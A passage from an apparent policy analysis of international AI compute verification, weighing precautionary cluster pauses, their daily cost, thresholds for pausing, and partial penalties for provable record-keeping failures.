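In an extreme case, the verifier could demand a precautionary pause, in which A switches off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. This would stop any forbidden run on those chips, but it would do nothing about a hidden data centre or a model that A had already copied elsewhere. At two dollars per chip-hour, a pause at the 100,000-chip site would cost $4.8 million a day, or $48 million for ten days.

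If B believes that a pause could prevent $10 billion of harm, it would want one whenever the chance of a violation was above about 0.5%. After A passed the 60-segment check, the estimated chance was still about that high, so B could justify pausing the site anyway. A would estimate the harm very differently. The two states therefore need to agree on the conditions for a pause before a dispute arises. The agreement imagined in War on the Rocks would likewise settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it.

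The last response is a partial penalty, or a full penalty that B applies only some of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest this to deter a state from committing one large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. But many ambiguous cases involve innocent states. If B penalised every flagged case in the first example, about five in six of the penalties would fall on states that had done nothing wrong. It would be fairer to attach partial penalties to failures that B can prove, such as missing logs, late replies or a broken seal. A state that repeatedly left its chip-hours unexplained would then be penalised for its poor records, even if nobody found out what the chips had been used for.
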